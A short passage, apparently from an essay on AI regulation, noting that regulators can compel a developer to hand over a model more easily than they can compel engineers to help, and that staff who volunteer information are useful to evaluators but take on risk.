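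A regulator can order a developer to hand over a model much more easily than it can compel an engineer to help, for example by explaining which settings get the best results or mentioning a problem nobody has asked about. A developer that resents the investigation could answer every question truthfully but slowly and as narrowly as possible. Employees who volunteer information would then be more valuable to the evaluator, but they would also be taking a greater risk.
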